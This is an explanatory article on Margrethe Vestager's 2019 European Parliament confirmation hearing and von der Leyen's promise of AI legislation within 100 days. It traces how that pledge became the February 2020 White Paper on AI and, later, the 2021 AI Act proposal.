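# Margrethe Vestager's 2019 confirmation hearing and the promise of AI legislation within 100 days

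## Who promised AI legislation, and what Vestager was nominated to do

At her confirmation hearing before committees of the European Parliament on 8 October 2019, Margrethe Vestager promised rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the first 100 days of her mandate, according to Science|Business' *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* (2019). Ursula von der Leyen, President-elect of the European Commission, had already made the promise in writing in July, using the word "legislation". The Commission published a consultation paper in February 2020 and a draft law, the AI Act, in April 2021. Whether that counts as keeping the promise is still in dispute.

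### How a Commissioner gets the job

The Commission is the EU's executive body. In 2019 it was to have 27 members, one from each member state except the United Kingdom, which was leaving. Appointing them takes several months. National leaders propose a President, whom Parliament elects, as it did with von der Leyen on 16 July 2019. Each government then suggests a candidate for the other posts. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, put Vestager forward in a letter. The letter is attached to the Council of the European Union's *Nomination of Ms Margrethe VESTAGER as Member of the European Commission* (2019), which went to the other governments on 6 August.

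The President-elect assigns the portfolios, and the Council, made up of the national governments, has to agree to the list. Von der Leyen announced her list on 10 September. Each nominee, now a Commissioner-designate, received a mission letter with her instructions for the next five years. Parliament then sent written questions, which Vestager answered before her public hearing, as Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager wants to put people at heart of her political action* describes.

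Parliament's only binding vote is on the Commission as a whole. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) cannot formally reject a single candidate, but they can force one out by threatening to reject them all. That autumn they turned down the French, Hungarian and Romanian candidates, Data Centre Review reported, and the new Commission started on 1 December instead of 1 November. Parliament approved it in late November by 461 votes to 157, according to ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI*.

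The delay moved the first day from 1 November to 1 December, which pushed the 100-day deadline for AI legislation from 8 February to 9 March 2020.

A promise at a hearing has no legal force, but the people who hear it are about to vote on whether the nominee takes office and, if she does, will deal with her for the next five years.

### What it means to put forward legislation

For most EU laws, only the Commission can make the formal proposal, which is a complete draft law. The Commission submits it to Parliament and the Council, which amend it, negotiate over it, and either adopt it or let it lapse. Parliament can pass a resolution asking for a proposal, and von der Leyen told her Commissioners to take part while MEPs were drafting such resolutions.

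Unlike a law, a White Paper is not binding. It sets out policy options for comment. EUbusiness reported that the Commission opened a public consultation when it published its White Paper on AI, with an announced closing date of 19 May 2020.

Von der Leyen's *Mission letter* (2019) to Didier Reynders, the Justice Commissioner, required proposals to be "evidence based, widely consulted upon" and backed by an impact assessment, a study of costs and benefits that the independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews. The same passage appears in the letters to other Commissioners. These requirements were hard to reconcile with a 100-day deadline. The Commission's rules normally allow twelve weeks (84 days) for a public consultation on a major proposal, so a Commission that opened one on its first day would have had 16 days left to read the replies, finish the impact assessment and settle the draft.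 To meet the requirements in 100 days, the departments would have needed to have most of the work under way before the Commission took office.

### The wording of the pledge

The pledge comes from *A Union that strives for more* (2019), the political guidelines that von der Leyen presented to Parliament on the day of her election. In the chapter on digital policy, she promised that in her "first 100 days in office" she would "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to "the human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence".

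The next sentence reads that "this should also look at" how Europe can use big data for innovations that create wealth. It is unclear whether "this" means the legislation or the approach, which matters because a law on ethics and a plan for exploiting data are not obviously the same document. A third sentence contains a promise, with no deadline, to prioritise investment in AI through the EU's long-term budget and partnerships with business.

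Von der Leyen set herself the same 100-day deadline for a legal instrument to secure fair minimum wages, measures for binding pay transparency, and a European Green Deal that would include a climate law. She was plainly willing to attach it to large and contested projects. The guidelines are, in their own words, "not an exhaustive work programme" and can be updated as circumstances change. The list may therefore omit things, but that doesn't make the items on it optional. When a future Commission President promises to "put forward legislation", the phrase ordinarily means a legislative proposal.

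### EU policy on AI before July 2019

Until then the EU had dealt with AI mostly through funding, coordination between governments and voluntary ethics guidelines. Governments had been discussing AI since a digital summit in September 2017, during Estonia's presidency of the Council. On 25 April 2018 the European Commission published a Communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. (A Communication is a policy statement and, like a White Paper, has no legal force.) *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* described AI as one of the most strategic technologies of the century and said that "a solid European framework is needed". At that point the framework covered investment and preparation for changes in the labour market as well as ethics and law. The Commission then worked out a Coordinated Plan on AI with the member states, which had already signed a declaration of cooperation.

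The Commission appointed 52 outside experts to a High-Level Expert Group. Its remit included recommendations on future policy and on "ethical, legal and societal issues", according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital technology, ran the group. Observers at its first meeting, on 27 June 2018, included the World Bank, the OECD and Japan's mission to the EU, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the AI HLG 1st meeting on 27th June 2018* (2018). The Commission wanted ethics guidelines from the group by March 2019, and the group presented them in April.

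The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can understand a system and overrule it;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability for what the system does.

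None of this was compulsory. The group had turned the requirements into a list of questions for developers to work through, and from late June 2019 businesses and public bodies tested whether the list was usable. The pilot was due to end on 1 December. About three weeks after it began, von der Leyen promised legislation.

### Was anyone expecting it?

That timing is the best reason to think the pledge caught people unprepared. The Commission had asked companies to test a voluntary scheme, and its next President promised a law before they could report back. Direct testimony of surprise is harder to find, and the reactions from that autumn mostly show people adjusting to a deadline they assumed was fixed.

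Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. Four days before Vestager's hearing, Bonefeld-Dahl (2019) wrote in *Three words of advice for the new Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that "the clock is already ticking" and urged the EU to speed up the use of AI while protecting citizens' rights. She described the pledge as a promise to present an EU "approach", which is milder than what von der Leyen had written. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, wanted the new Commissioners to study the effects of recent EU technology rules before making more.

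Independent experts did not seem to know what the law would contain. On 30 September, J. Scott Marcus of the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel published *Questions to Sylvie Goulard, Commissioner designate for Internal Market* (Marcus, 2019). He asked which aspects of AI were "ripe for public policy interventions", suggesting liability for machine learning as a possible answer, and where intervention would be premature. These are questions for the start of a policy process, though the promised law was by then perhaps five months away.

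The Commission's DG CONNECT took the 100-day pledge literally in a briefing book it wrote for the incoming commissioners after the mission letters went out. The book leaked. Eurosmart's *DG CONNECT's digital priorities addressed to Commissioners-elect Margarethe Vestager and Sylvie Goulard*, a summary of the book by a digital security industry association, lists a "Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence" as a proposal for adoption within the first 100 days, with four departments sharing the work. The Digital Services Act, a planned law on online platforms, was due by the end of 2020.

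The summary contains serious but sketchy ideas for a law, and is far from a draft. The framework would be inspired by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, and would keep unethical AI systems off the European market. It would leave existing consumer protection and product safety rules in place. Since nobody can list every possible outcome of an AI system in advance, DG CONNECT looked to the regulation of medicines, where side effects are treated statistically. It also worried that autonomous decisions would make it harder to say who had caused a harm. The department's planning shows that officials understood "legislation" literally, but not that they had been ready for it in July.

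### Why von der Leyen made the promise

Von der Leyen probably made the promise partly to win votes in Parliament. She had not stood as a lead candidate in the European elections, and she needed support from beyond her own centre-right group. Agroportal (2019) reported that her guidelines contained promises meant to win over liberals and socialists. In the guidelines, she credits her talks with Parliament's political groups and the priorities of the national leaders. The need for votes is a convincing explanation for the programme as a whole, but a weaker one for the AI promise, because a law on AI ethics is less clearly an offer to any one group than a minimum wage is to socialists.

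The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Europe Sets Sights on AI Regulation Within 100 Days*, linked the promise to politicians' alarm about social scoring, facial recognition and biased systems that sift applications for jobs, loans and education. It said the same politicians also feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and saw a strong regulatory framework as the best chance of catching up. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons (2019), thought von der Leyen wanted the EU to be a "regulatory pacesetter", as it had been under her predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker.

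Her own text fits Rauer's reading best. Just before the pledge, she calls for a European way of balancing the wide use of data against privacy, safety and ethics. She says that the EU "already achieved this" with the GDPR and notes that many countries have followed. AI legislation would be the next example. In October, the Centre for European Policy's *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019) argued on more domestic grounds that common ethical requirements would stop each member state from writing its own. That may explain the word "coordinated" in the pledge.

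### Who was to do the work

Vestager had been Competition Commissioner since November 2014 and was known for multi-billion-euro fines on Google. Von der Leyen gave her that job again and a second one, as Executive Vice-President for "a Europe fit for the digital age". The mission letter, as quoted in *New European Commission gives Margrethe Vestager a key role on copyright issues* (Legrand, 2019), described this as a "dual function".

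As Competition Commissioner, Vestager had her own department, with investigators and case files. Her digital policy role as Executive Vice-President was to coordinate other people's work. She chaired a group of Commissioners and drew on the Commission's central secretariat, an arrangement JD Supra described at the time.

Many observers cared more about how the two roles would mix than about AI. A competition enforcer must disregard where a company comes from, while her digital role involved strengthening Europe's technological leadership. Bruegel's *Questions to the Competition Commissioner-designate* (2019) gave the example of Siemens and Alstom, two European train manufacturers whose merger the Commission had blocked earlier that year. The case raised the question of whether someone charged with building up European industry could take that decision again. Bruegel also doubted that one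 person would have time for both jobs. MEPs had already asked her in writing how she would keep the two roles separate.

Under her mission letter, Vestager was to coordinate work on a European approach to AI, including its human and ethical implications, and to explore the use of non-personalised big data. Two law firms' summaries, Stibbe's *Margrethe Vestager to play matchmaker between enforcement and regulation* and DLA Piper's *Commissioner Vestager's Mission Letter* (2019), describe these tasks but give no deadline. Packt Hub reported that the letter set a deadline of the first 100 days. A Danish minister's letter to Vestager, on the website of the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, supports this by welcoming the aim of delivering "a European approach to artificial intelligence" within that time. The deadline therefore very likely carried over from the guidelines, but it now applied to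 an "approach" rather than "legislation".

The Internal Market Commissioner was to lead the work from day to day. Von der Leyen first chose Sylvie Goulard of France for the post. The *Lettre de mission* (2019) that von der Leyen sent her, in French, put Goulard in charge of work on "a coordinated European approach" to AI and on "the new legislation" on digital services. This letter too mentions an approach to AI rather than legislation, and it gives no date. Goulard would have worked under Vestager's guidance, but she would have been responsible for DG CONNECT, the department that ran the expert group and was planning the framework. Marcus compared the arrangement to Vice-President Andrus Ansip's coordination of digital policy in the previous Commission.

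The word "legislation" still appeared in the instructions to only one Commissioner, Reynders, at Justice. He was to "contribute to the legislation on a coordinated approach" to AI's human and ethical implications and see that it protected fundamental rights. Von der Leyen had therefore not dropped the idea of a law, but the two Commissioners with most of the responsibility for AI could arguably have fulfilled their instructions with an ambitious policy paper.

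Two days after Vestager's hearing, Parliament rejected Goulard. This left the post that controlled DG CONNECT without a nominee until France put forward Thierry Breton. His mission letter is dated 1 December, the day the 100 days began.

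## What Vestager told Parliament about AI

Vestager gave Parliament her version of the 100-day pledge twice, in written answers shortly before her confirmation hearing and then in person on 8 October 2019. She was more careful in writing than von der Leyen had been. Her promise in person is harder to determine because people who followed the hearing reported it in different words.

### The written answers

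In *Tweġibiet lill-Parlament Ewropew Kwestjonarju lill-Kummissarju Nnominat*, the Maltese version of her answers on Parliament's website, Vestager responded to the industry committee's questions about AI legislation. The committee asked what she planned to do about it within the first 100 days, the period in which von der Leyen had promised it. It also asked how she would apply the Commission's "one in, one out" principle, under which new burdens have to replace old ones, to legislative proposals on AI.

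*Europe Fit for Digital Age Ambitions*, published by AALEP, an association of lobbyists in Brussels, includes the English text of Vestager's reply. She wrote that it was "our intention" in the first 100 days "to put forward proposals developing the European approach for Artificial Intelligence". This was less firm than von der Leyen's promise, and it replaced "legislation" with "proposals". A Commission proposal is usually a draft law, but the word can also mean a set of policy ideas, and Vestager did not specify "legislative" proposals.

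The wording looks deliberate, because she gave the same sentence word for word to the industry committee and the internal market committee, which had asked different questions about AI. Her paragraph on consulting people about AI also closely follows her paragraph on the Digital Services Act, but only the latter mentions a "legislative initiative". Agence Europe kept this contrast in its summary of her answers, where it wrote that she would lead work on a "legislative digital services act" and on "a European model of artificial intelligence".

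Other passages point towards a law. She wrote that "our new rules" would be "targeted, proportionate and easy to comply with", and she named AI as one of the complex subjects on which good legislative proposals depend on consultation. She also said that her main focus would be delivering the initiatives in the political guidelines, which promised legislation. The answers read as if she expected to propose a law on AI at some point but did not want to commit to a date.

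Vestager was firmer about consultation, which she said would have to be "wide and thorough" and include the businesses and public bodies testing the ethics guidelines. That test was due to end on 1 December, so their feedback would arrive just as the 100 days began.

She also announced a review of the EU's existing laws on product safety and on liability, which determines who pays when a product causes harm. She said consumers should have the same protection whether they buy a traditional product or a "smart" one, and gave fridges, watches and voice-controlled assistants as examples. This was the most concrete thing she said about the content of AI policy, though a review would not necessarily lead to new legislation.

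The internal market committee asked Vestager how she would make sure that machine-learning algorithms were transparent and explainable, used high-quality data, and did not expose consumers to discrimination or unfair commercial practices. She replied that AI should respect fundamental rights and be "lawful, ethical and robust", but said nothing specific about explanations or data quality.

Her answers also wrongly date the ethics guidelines to June 2019, in both the English and the Maltese text. The High-Level Expert Group had presented them in April, and the confusion may have arisen because testing began in June. One of the two passages also says that "we adopted" the guidelines, which is misleading because outside experts wrote them and they remained voluntary.

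### How the hearing went

The European Parliament (2019) scheduled the hearing for 14:30. Edelman, a communications firm, and Regulating for Globalization (2019), a trade law blog, report that it lasted about three hours, while *Competition-related takeaways from Vestager's European Parliament Hearing*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives three and a half. The committees on economic and monetary affairs (ECON), industry, research and energy (ITRE), and the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) asked the questions. Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager pledges 'to make Europe more like itself'* counts four committees, perhaps including one that took part without a leading role.

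Edelman counted 13 questions on digital policy and 10 on competition. The 13 covered the Digital Services Act, digital taxation and small businesses as well as AI, so AI can't have taken up more than a modest part of the hearing, though Edelman calls it a popular topic.

Vestager raised AI in her opening statement. AK Europa (2019), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reported that she described its benefits for healthcare, transport and the fight against climate change, and said that it should support human decisions. She also spoke of the need to win people's trust. According to Cunningham (2019), a public affairs manager in Brussels, she used the phrase "trust by design", meaning that developers should build trustworthiness into a system from the start.

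### Rules, legislation, proposals or an approach?

Parliament filmed the hearing, but a full written transcript is hard to find. The accounts in circulation come mostly from journalists, law firms and consultancies, and they differ on what Vestager said she would deliver in 100 days:

- Cunningham reported a "legislative proposal".
- Bloomberg's *Vestager Vows Big-Tech Clampdown in Audition for New EU Job* and Science|Business reported "rules".
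- The law firm Covington, in *Vestager outlines portfolio plans in European Parliament confirmation hearing* (2019), reported "proposals" for a framework on the ethical design and use of AI.
- AK Europa reported a "coordinated approach".

Only a draft law would satisfy Cunningham's version, while a policy paper could plausibly satisfy AK Europa's and perhaps Covington's. "Rules" sounds like law, but in 2019 people in Brussels also talked about unenforceable ethical rules.

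The best evidence of what MEPs thought they had heard is a transcript, *Hearing of Margrethe Vestager* (Geese, 2019). Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, published it the day after the hearing to record her own exchanges with Vestager. Geese asked about the "legislative framework for artificial intelligence" that, she said, Vestager had already mentioned and promised within 100 days. Vestager did not correct this description in her answer, but at the end she spoke of how "to put a framework in place", leaving out "legislative".

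That isn't proof that Vestager promised a draft law. Geese may have been attributing von der Leyen's promise to her, and a nominee facing three hours of questions has little reason to correct an adjective. But Vestager didn't take an easy opportunity to say she meant something less than legislation, in front of the MEPs who would hold her to it. An MEP could reasonably have left the room expecting a draft law by the spring.

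### Could anyone write a law in 100 days?

Before the hearing, the consultancy FleishmanHillard had pointed out that a twelve-week public consultation would leave a "record-breaking 16 days" to produce the law.

The twelve-week consultation period comes from the Better Regulation Guidelines, the Commission's internal instructions for preparing policy. FleishmanHillard described it as a legal requirement, but the EU treaties set no minimum length. They require only that the Commission consult widely before it proposes legislation, except in cases of exceptional urgency. The Commission could legally have held a shorter consultation, but it would have had to explain why its first big technology law deserved less scrutiny than its own instructions call for. Von der Leyen had also just told every Commissioner to consult widely.

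Officials can also start drafting before the consultation closes, so 16 days underestimates the time they have to write the text. The risk is that they make the main choices before reading all the replies, and the consultation becomes a formality. Sixteen days is still about right as the time they have for taking the public's answers seriously.

No account of the hearing mentions an MEP raising this sum with Vestager. According to Edelman, MEPs asked more generally whether legislation within 100 days was over-ambitious and might hamper innovation, and she replied, "we are in a hurry". Bloomberg also reported that Europe was "in a hurry" with its AI strategy.

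Vestager may not have said "we're in a hurry" about AI. In Geese's transcript, the phrase comes in an answer about the Digital Services Act, in which she explains why the EU should make the most of the rules it already has. She could easily have used such an ordinary phrase twice, but press quotations from the hearing are approximate. Edelman's version of her best-known line on bias, for example, differs slightly from the one Geese transcribed. The claim that the hurry "points to the global arms race on AI leadership" is Edelman's interpretation.

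Science|Business quotes a fuller remark that is clearly about AI. Vestager said that the Commission needed feedback from "many, many businesses", but also that "you have to act fast". She doesn't explain in any of the accounts how the Commission would do both. The simplest way would have been to publish a policy paper instead of a draft law, because a policy paper can go out before the public consultation and serve as the basis for it. Her written promise of "proposals" allowed for that, but nobody reports her telling MEPs that this was the plan.

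### Over-regulation

Vestager promised to be "very careful not to over-regulate", Science|Business reported. Edelman adds that she would do this by listening closely to the people affected. Nobody reports her naming an AI use that the law should leave alone, or giving a test for when a rule goes too far, so the promise was hard to disagree with and would be hard to enforce.

Her written answer on "one in, one out" was somewhat more specific. She wrote that each legislative proposal creating new burdens should remove equivalent ones in the same policy area, and that the Commission would look at the area as a whole. She did not say what this would mean for AI. The EU had no general AI law to cut back, so the savings would have had to come from elsewhere in digital policy.

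### Bias and human oversight

The exchange with Geese is the most substantial one on AI in the published accounts. Geese said studies had shown that automated systems often disadvantaged women, people of colour, LGBTQI people and the poor, and asked how Vestager would make sure that "algorithmic systems as a whole" did not discriminate, especially where the data was biased.

Vestager shared the concern, warning that AI systems, left alone, could "cement the inequalities that we have already". She said her usual line was "you can have your AI when I have a gender-balanced society". She explained that an AI system is only as good as its data and treats the patterns in that data as correct. For example, if a company that has mostly hired men uses its past hiring decisions to train a system to sort job applications, the system may learn to favor men.

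She turned to the ethics guidelines for a remedy, citing a principle that she thought was "number 5". The fifth of the seven requirements does cover diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. She said that developers who do not design the bias out of a system need human oversight to correct it. She added that feedback from businesses testing the guidelines would show how this worked, and called bias "one of the core questions" for the future framework.

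Vestager explained the problem well but said little about how she would prevent discrimination, which was what Geese had asked. The guidelines were not binding, and she did not say that the law would require companies to test their data, let outsiders inspect their systems or compensate people who had suffered discrimination. Human oversight also has limits. A reviewer may share the system's bias or trust its recommendation, and someone who sees one application at a time may never notice a pattern across thousands. Still, she treated bias as something the framework had to address, which went further than what she had written to the internal market committee.

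Geese also asked about online advertising that uses personal data to target people, and its role in disinformation. She asked whether Vestager would take practices such as microtargeting "completely off the table". Vestager agreed there was "a lot to do" but said she did not yet know the details of the Digital Services Act. Both treated targeted advertising as a matter for platform law, although it relies heavily on machine learning.

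### China, the United States and "purpose"

Vestager told MEPs that some people credit China with an unbeatable supply of data and America with the deepest pockets. Europe's own strength, she said, was "purpose". Science|Business took this as a defence of Europe's readiness to regulate. She argued that Europe could not lead in AI "without ethical guidelines", and that an AI that serves humans would be a different kind of AI from its rivals'. Edelman reported that the purposes she had in mind were mainly in healthcare, the environment and mobility.

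The claim assumes that customers prefer technology they can trust and that European companies will supply it. Vestager offered no evidence for either assumption in the published accounts. Europe would also need money, and Cunningham reports her saying that it lagged far behind its competitors in AI investment. She emphasized purpose at the hearing, but her written answers had called for more investment, more available data and more talent as well as more trust. Her actual position was closer to saying that Europe needed all of these at once.

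### Which risks came up

The risks discussed in Vestager's written answers and in published accounts of the hearing were discrimination, the weakening of human decision-making, opaque algorithms, unfair treatment of consumers, unsafe products, and uncertainty over who is accountable for harm. MEPs also worried that regulation would hold back European companies.

None of these sources mentions general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, or the dangers of AI far more capable than the systems of 2019. Her written answers describe AI as "self-learning and self-improving algorithms", but the problems she names are accountability and social acceptance, not loss of human control, and her examples are self-driving cars and medical procedures. Advanced AI was clearly not a theme of the hearing, though an MEP may have mentioned it in passing, since nobody wrote up all 23 questions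 in detail.

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that could write passable text on almost any topic, because it feared misuse. But MEPs and Vestager mostly discussed AI as a component of particular products and decisions, as the ethics guidelines did.

### Two jobs, and the groups' verdict

The main objection to Vestager concerned her combination of two roles and had little to do with AI. Two conservative MEPs called the combination an "inherent conflict of interest", AK Europa reports. According to Covington, Vestager said that this was the first question she had asked herself when von der Leyen offered her both roles. She answered that independence in law enforcement was "non-negotiable" and that the Commissioners took competition decisions jointly. In writing, she had also cited the Commission's lawyers, its chief economist and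 the European courts as checks. These checks protect individual competition cases fairly well, but they do less to stop a Commissioner's experience as an enforcer from influencing the laws she proposes. Vestager regarded that influence as an advantage.

According to Edelman, every political group except the Eurosceptic far right backed Vestager. Her own liberal group, Renew Europe, was delighted. In its *Vestager lives up to expectations* (2019), Nicola Beer, a German vice-president of Parliament, called her "the best woman for the job". AK Europa found her confident but sometimes vague, especially on industrial strategy.

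The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, was the least satisfied of the mainstream groups. Bloomberg reported that Esther de Lange, a Dutch vice-chair of the group, saw a "clear incompatibility" between the two roles. De Lange argued that Vestager could not fine Google or Apple and also count on their cooperation with a digital industrial strategy. She was criticising the job more than the candidate, and von der Leyen, who had designed the job, came from the same political family. In the EPP Group's *Vestager doubts about structure of portfolio*, de Lange called for action to stop large companies from building monopolies and warned, "Our Group will measure her by her promises today."

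## Was the 100-day promise kept?

By the end of its first 100 days, in March 2020, the Commission had published a White Paper on AI but no draft law. Observers disagreed about whether it had kept the promise, partly because they had different versions of the promise in mind.

### A late start

The internal market and industry committees rejected Sylvie Goulard on 10 October 2019 by 82 votes to 29, according to The Irish Times' *French nominee for European Commission rejected by MEPs*. The EU's anti-fraud office was investigating her at the time. Euronews' *Sylvie Goulard rejected by members of European Parliament* (2019) reported that the French president's office called her the victim of a "political game".

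France then chose Thierry Breton, a former economy minister who ran the IT company Atos. Von der Leyen issued his mission letter on 7 November and MEPs questioned him a week later, according to European Sources Online. The letter dated 1 December is presumably a reissue for his first day in office. "I won't be the voice of regulation on AI," he told the MEPs, as quoted in Edelman's *Thierry Breton, Commissioner-Designate for the Internal Market says*. He may only have meant that Vestager would speak for the Commission on the subject. But DG CONNECT, the department he was about to take over, was planning the law, and the deadline was less than four months away.

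The Commission's late start moved the deadline to 9 March 2020. If the Commission had started on 1 November, even the White Paper would have missed the deadline, unless officials had finished it sooner.

### From "legislation" to "White Paper"

Vestager's mission letter kept the 100-day deadline but no longer mentioned legislation. Bruegel's *The European AI policy* (2020), an announcement of a closed-door workshop with her, quotes the letter's instruction to "coordinate the work on a European approach" to AI in the first 100 days.

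Von der Leyen did not repeat the 100-day promise when she presented her team to Parliament on 27 November, just before the vote on the whole Commission. The European Parliament's *Présentation, par la présidente élue de la Commission, du collège des commissaires* (2019) records her saying, in German, that Europe had to set the framework for the world on AI, as it had done with the GDPR. The comparison implies legislation, since the GDPR is a law, but she gave no date for it.

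In *#EUinTwo*, a commentary for FleishmanHillard, Crispin Maenpaa (2020) wrote that policymakers gradually moved from promising "legislation" to talking of a "legislative initiative", and then to a non-legislative White Paper. He also wrote that the July timetable had surprised industry, Commission departments and even some of the new Commissioners-designate. If so, the people who had to write the law had not planned for it, which would explain the retreat.

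By January Vestager was discussing a White Paper publicly. Bruegel announced that her workshop on 21 January would help to set out a policy and regulatory approach in a White Paper, and described her task as preparing an "AI strategy". On 27 January she told Parliament's legal affairs committee, "We have not finalised the white paper", according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans*.

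Two days later the Commission adopted its work programme for 2020, which made the change official. *Annex I*, the programme's list of new initiatives, included a "non-legislative" White Paper due in the first quarter. A "legislative" "follow-up" on safety, liability, fundamental rights and data, with an impact assessment, was not due until the fourth quarter, so no draft law was planned by March.

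In mid-February Vestager said that companies, governments and the public would have 12 weeks to comment (Kroet, 2020, *EU businesses' views on AI policy paper welcome for 12 weeks*). By then the softer version of the pledge had reached the specialist press. Agence Europe's *Commission is finalising its proposals on artificial intelligence and data* described von der Leyen's pledge as a commitment to present "a strategy". Neither von der Leyen nor Vestager said in any of these statements that the plan had changed.

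### What the White Paper proposed

The Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020, day 80, with a data strategy and a report on safety and liability. The white paper aimed to create an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust".

"Excellence" meant money, research and skills. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI for a decade. It estimated that Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. Its plans included testing centres, master's programmes and help for small companies.

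The part on "trust" dealt with regulation and reads like the outline of a law. The Commission argued that existing laws on safety, privacy and discrimination already applied to AI but were hard to enforce when nobody could tell how a system had reached a decision. Product safety law dealt mainly with risks present when a product went on sale, but an AI system can change later through updates or further learning. Feedback from over 350 organisations in the test of the ethics guidelines also showed that the law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

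The main duties would apply only to high-risk AI. An application would normally have to meet two conditions:

- It belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts.
- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death or serious effects on someone's legal rights.

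A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but normally not the second, because a scheduling error rarely does serious harm. The Commission named recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification as uses that would count as high-risk in any sector.

The Commission's test for high-risk AI left a lot open. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, called the definition "slightly tautological" because it explains high risk as significant risk in sectors with significant risks. The Commission's examples are also not quite consistent. It illustrated human oversight of high-risk AI with a rejected credit card application, although it had not included finance among its suggested high-risk sectors.

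For high-risk AI, the Commission considered these duties:

- Training data would have to cover the relevant dangerous situations and represent people well enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Companies would keep records of how they built and tested a system and, in some cases, the data itself.
- They would explain what the system could do, how accurate it was and where its limits lay.
- Systems would have to be accurate, cope with errors and resist manipulation.
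- People would have to oversee them, for example by approving a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, or by being able to stop a driverless car.

The duty on training data went further than anything Vestager had told Geese at the hearing.

The Commission favoured checking compliance through a "prior conformity assessment", in which a system would be tested, inspected or certified before it went on sale. The checks could cover the algorithm and the training data, and systems that kept learning might need repeated checks. A company whose system failed might have to retrain it in the EU. Foreign companies would face the same rules, and national authorities would continue to monitor products after sale. Companies whose AI was not high-risk could apply for a voluntary quality label, but its requirements would bind them once they used it.

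At the launch, von der Leyen said high-risk systems "have to be tested and certified" before they reach the market, and compared this to the checks on cars, cosmetics and toys (von der Leyen, 2020, *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy*). That was firmer than the White Paper, where the Commission wrote only that it considered such checks necessary "at this stage".

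### Facial recognition and the leaked draft

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance in a public place by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It differs from authentication, where a system checks that one person is who they claim to be, as at an automated passport gate.

A leaked draft of the White Paper, 18 pages long and dated December 2019, included the option of a "time-limited ban" on facial recognition in public spaces. According to TechSpot's *The European Union considering temporary facial recognition ban*, the ban would have lasted three to five years while experts worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. It would have exempted research and "security purposes", which might have let a lot of police use continue.

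The headlines made the ban sound more likely than it was. Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* pointed out that the Commission wrote in the same draft that it would be "preferable" to concentrate on fully applying the GDPR. MEPs disagreed about a ban when Vestager met them on 27 January. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, supported it, while Axel Voss, a German conservative, opposed it. Vestager told them that the Commission had not decided. Yet Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* reported that a draft dated 21 January had already dropped the idea.

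In the final White Paper, the Commission noted that EU data protection law already prohibited this kind of identification in principle, with limited exceptions. It promised a "broad European debate" about which circumstances, "if any", might justify using it in public. Kayser-Bril objected that the Commission did not seem to consider prohibiting any AI system. He was right that the White Paper proposed no new ban, though the words "if any" left room for one.

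### The consultation

The consultation opened on 19 February. By March the Commission had moved the closing date from 19 May to 31 May, according to Cullen International's *Quick guide to possible new EU rules on AI* (2020). It closed on 14 June, and the delay was most likely due to the Covid-19 pandemic. The consultation ran for nearly four months, longer than the 100 days von der Leyen had allowed for producing the law.

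The Commission received more than 1,250 replies, a figure that includes both survey responses and separate position papers, according to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020). Thomas Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a summary for the law journal eucrim, gives the main results of the survey:

| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Feared that AI would breach fundamental rights | 90% |
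| Wanted to limit new rules to high-risk AI | 42.5% |
| Were sceptical of that limit | 30.6% |
| Wanted to revise the EU's product liability law to cover risks from certain AI | 60.7% |
| Wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI | 47% |

The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Among respondents, the Commission's most important design choice, limiting the main duties to high-risk AI, had more supporters than doubters but no majority. Enough respondents doubted it to justify consulting on it.

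On 27 May, while the consultation was running, the European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* delayed the draft law further, from the end of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021. Wahl wrote in December that the Commission was still considering four options, ranging from a non-binding "soft-law approach" to a binding law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

### Kept, broken or rightly missed?

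Informa Connect's *The New EU AI and Data Strategy* (2020), a competition law commentary, described the February package as "delivering on the promise" to put forward legislation. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the package contained no legislation, only two policy statements, a White Paper and a report.

There is a better argument that the Commission kept its word. Vestager had promised "proposals", and her mission letter asked for work on an "approach". By day 80 the Commission had scheduled a legislative proposal and published a test for high-risk AI, a set of duties and a way to enforce them, in enough detail for companies and campaigners to debate. *European Commission presents strategies for data and AI*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, made the more modest claim that the papers did not amount to a comprehensive legal framework but clearly indicated what would come next.

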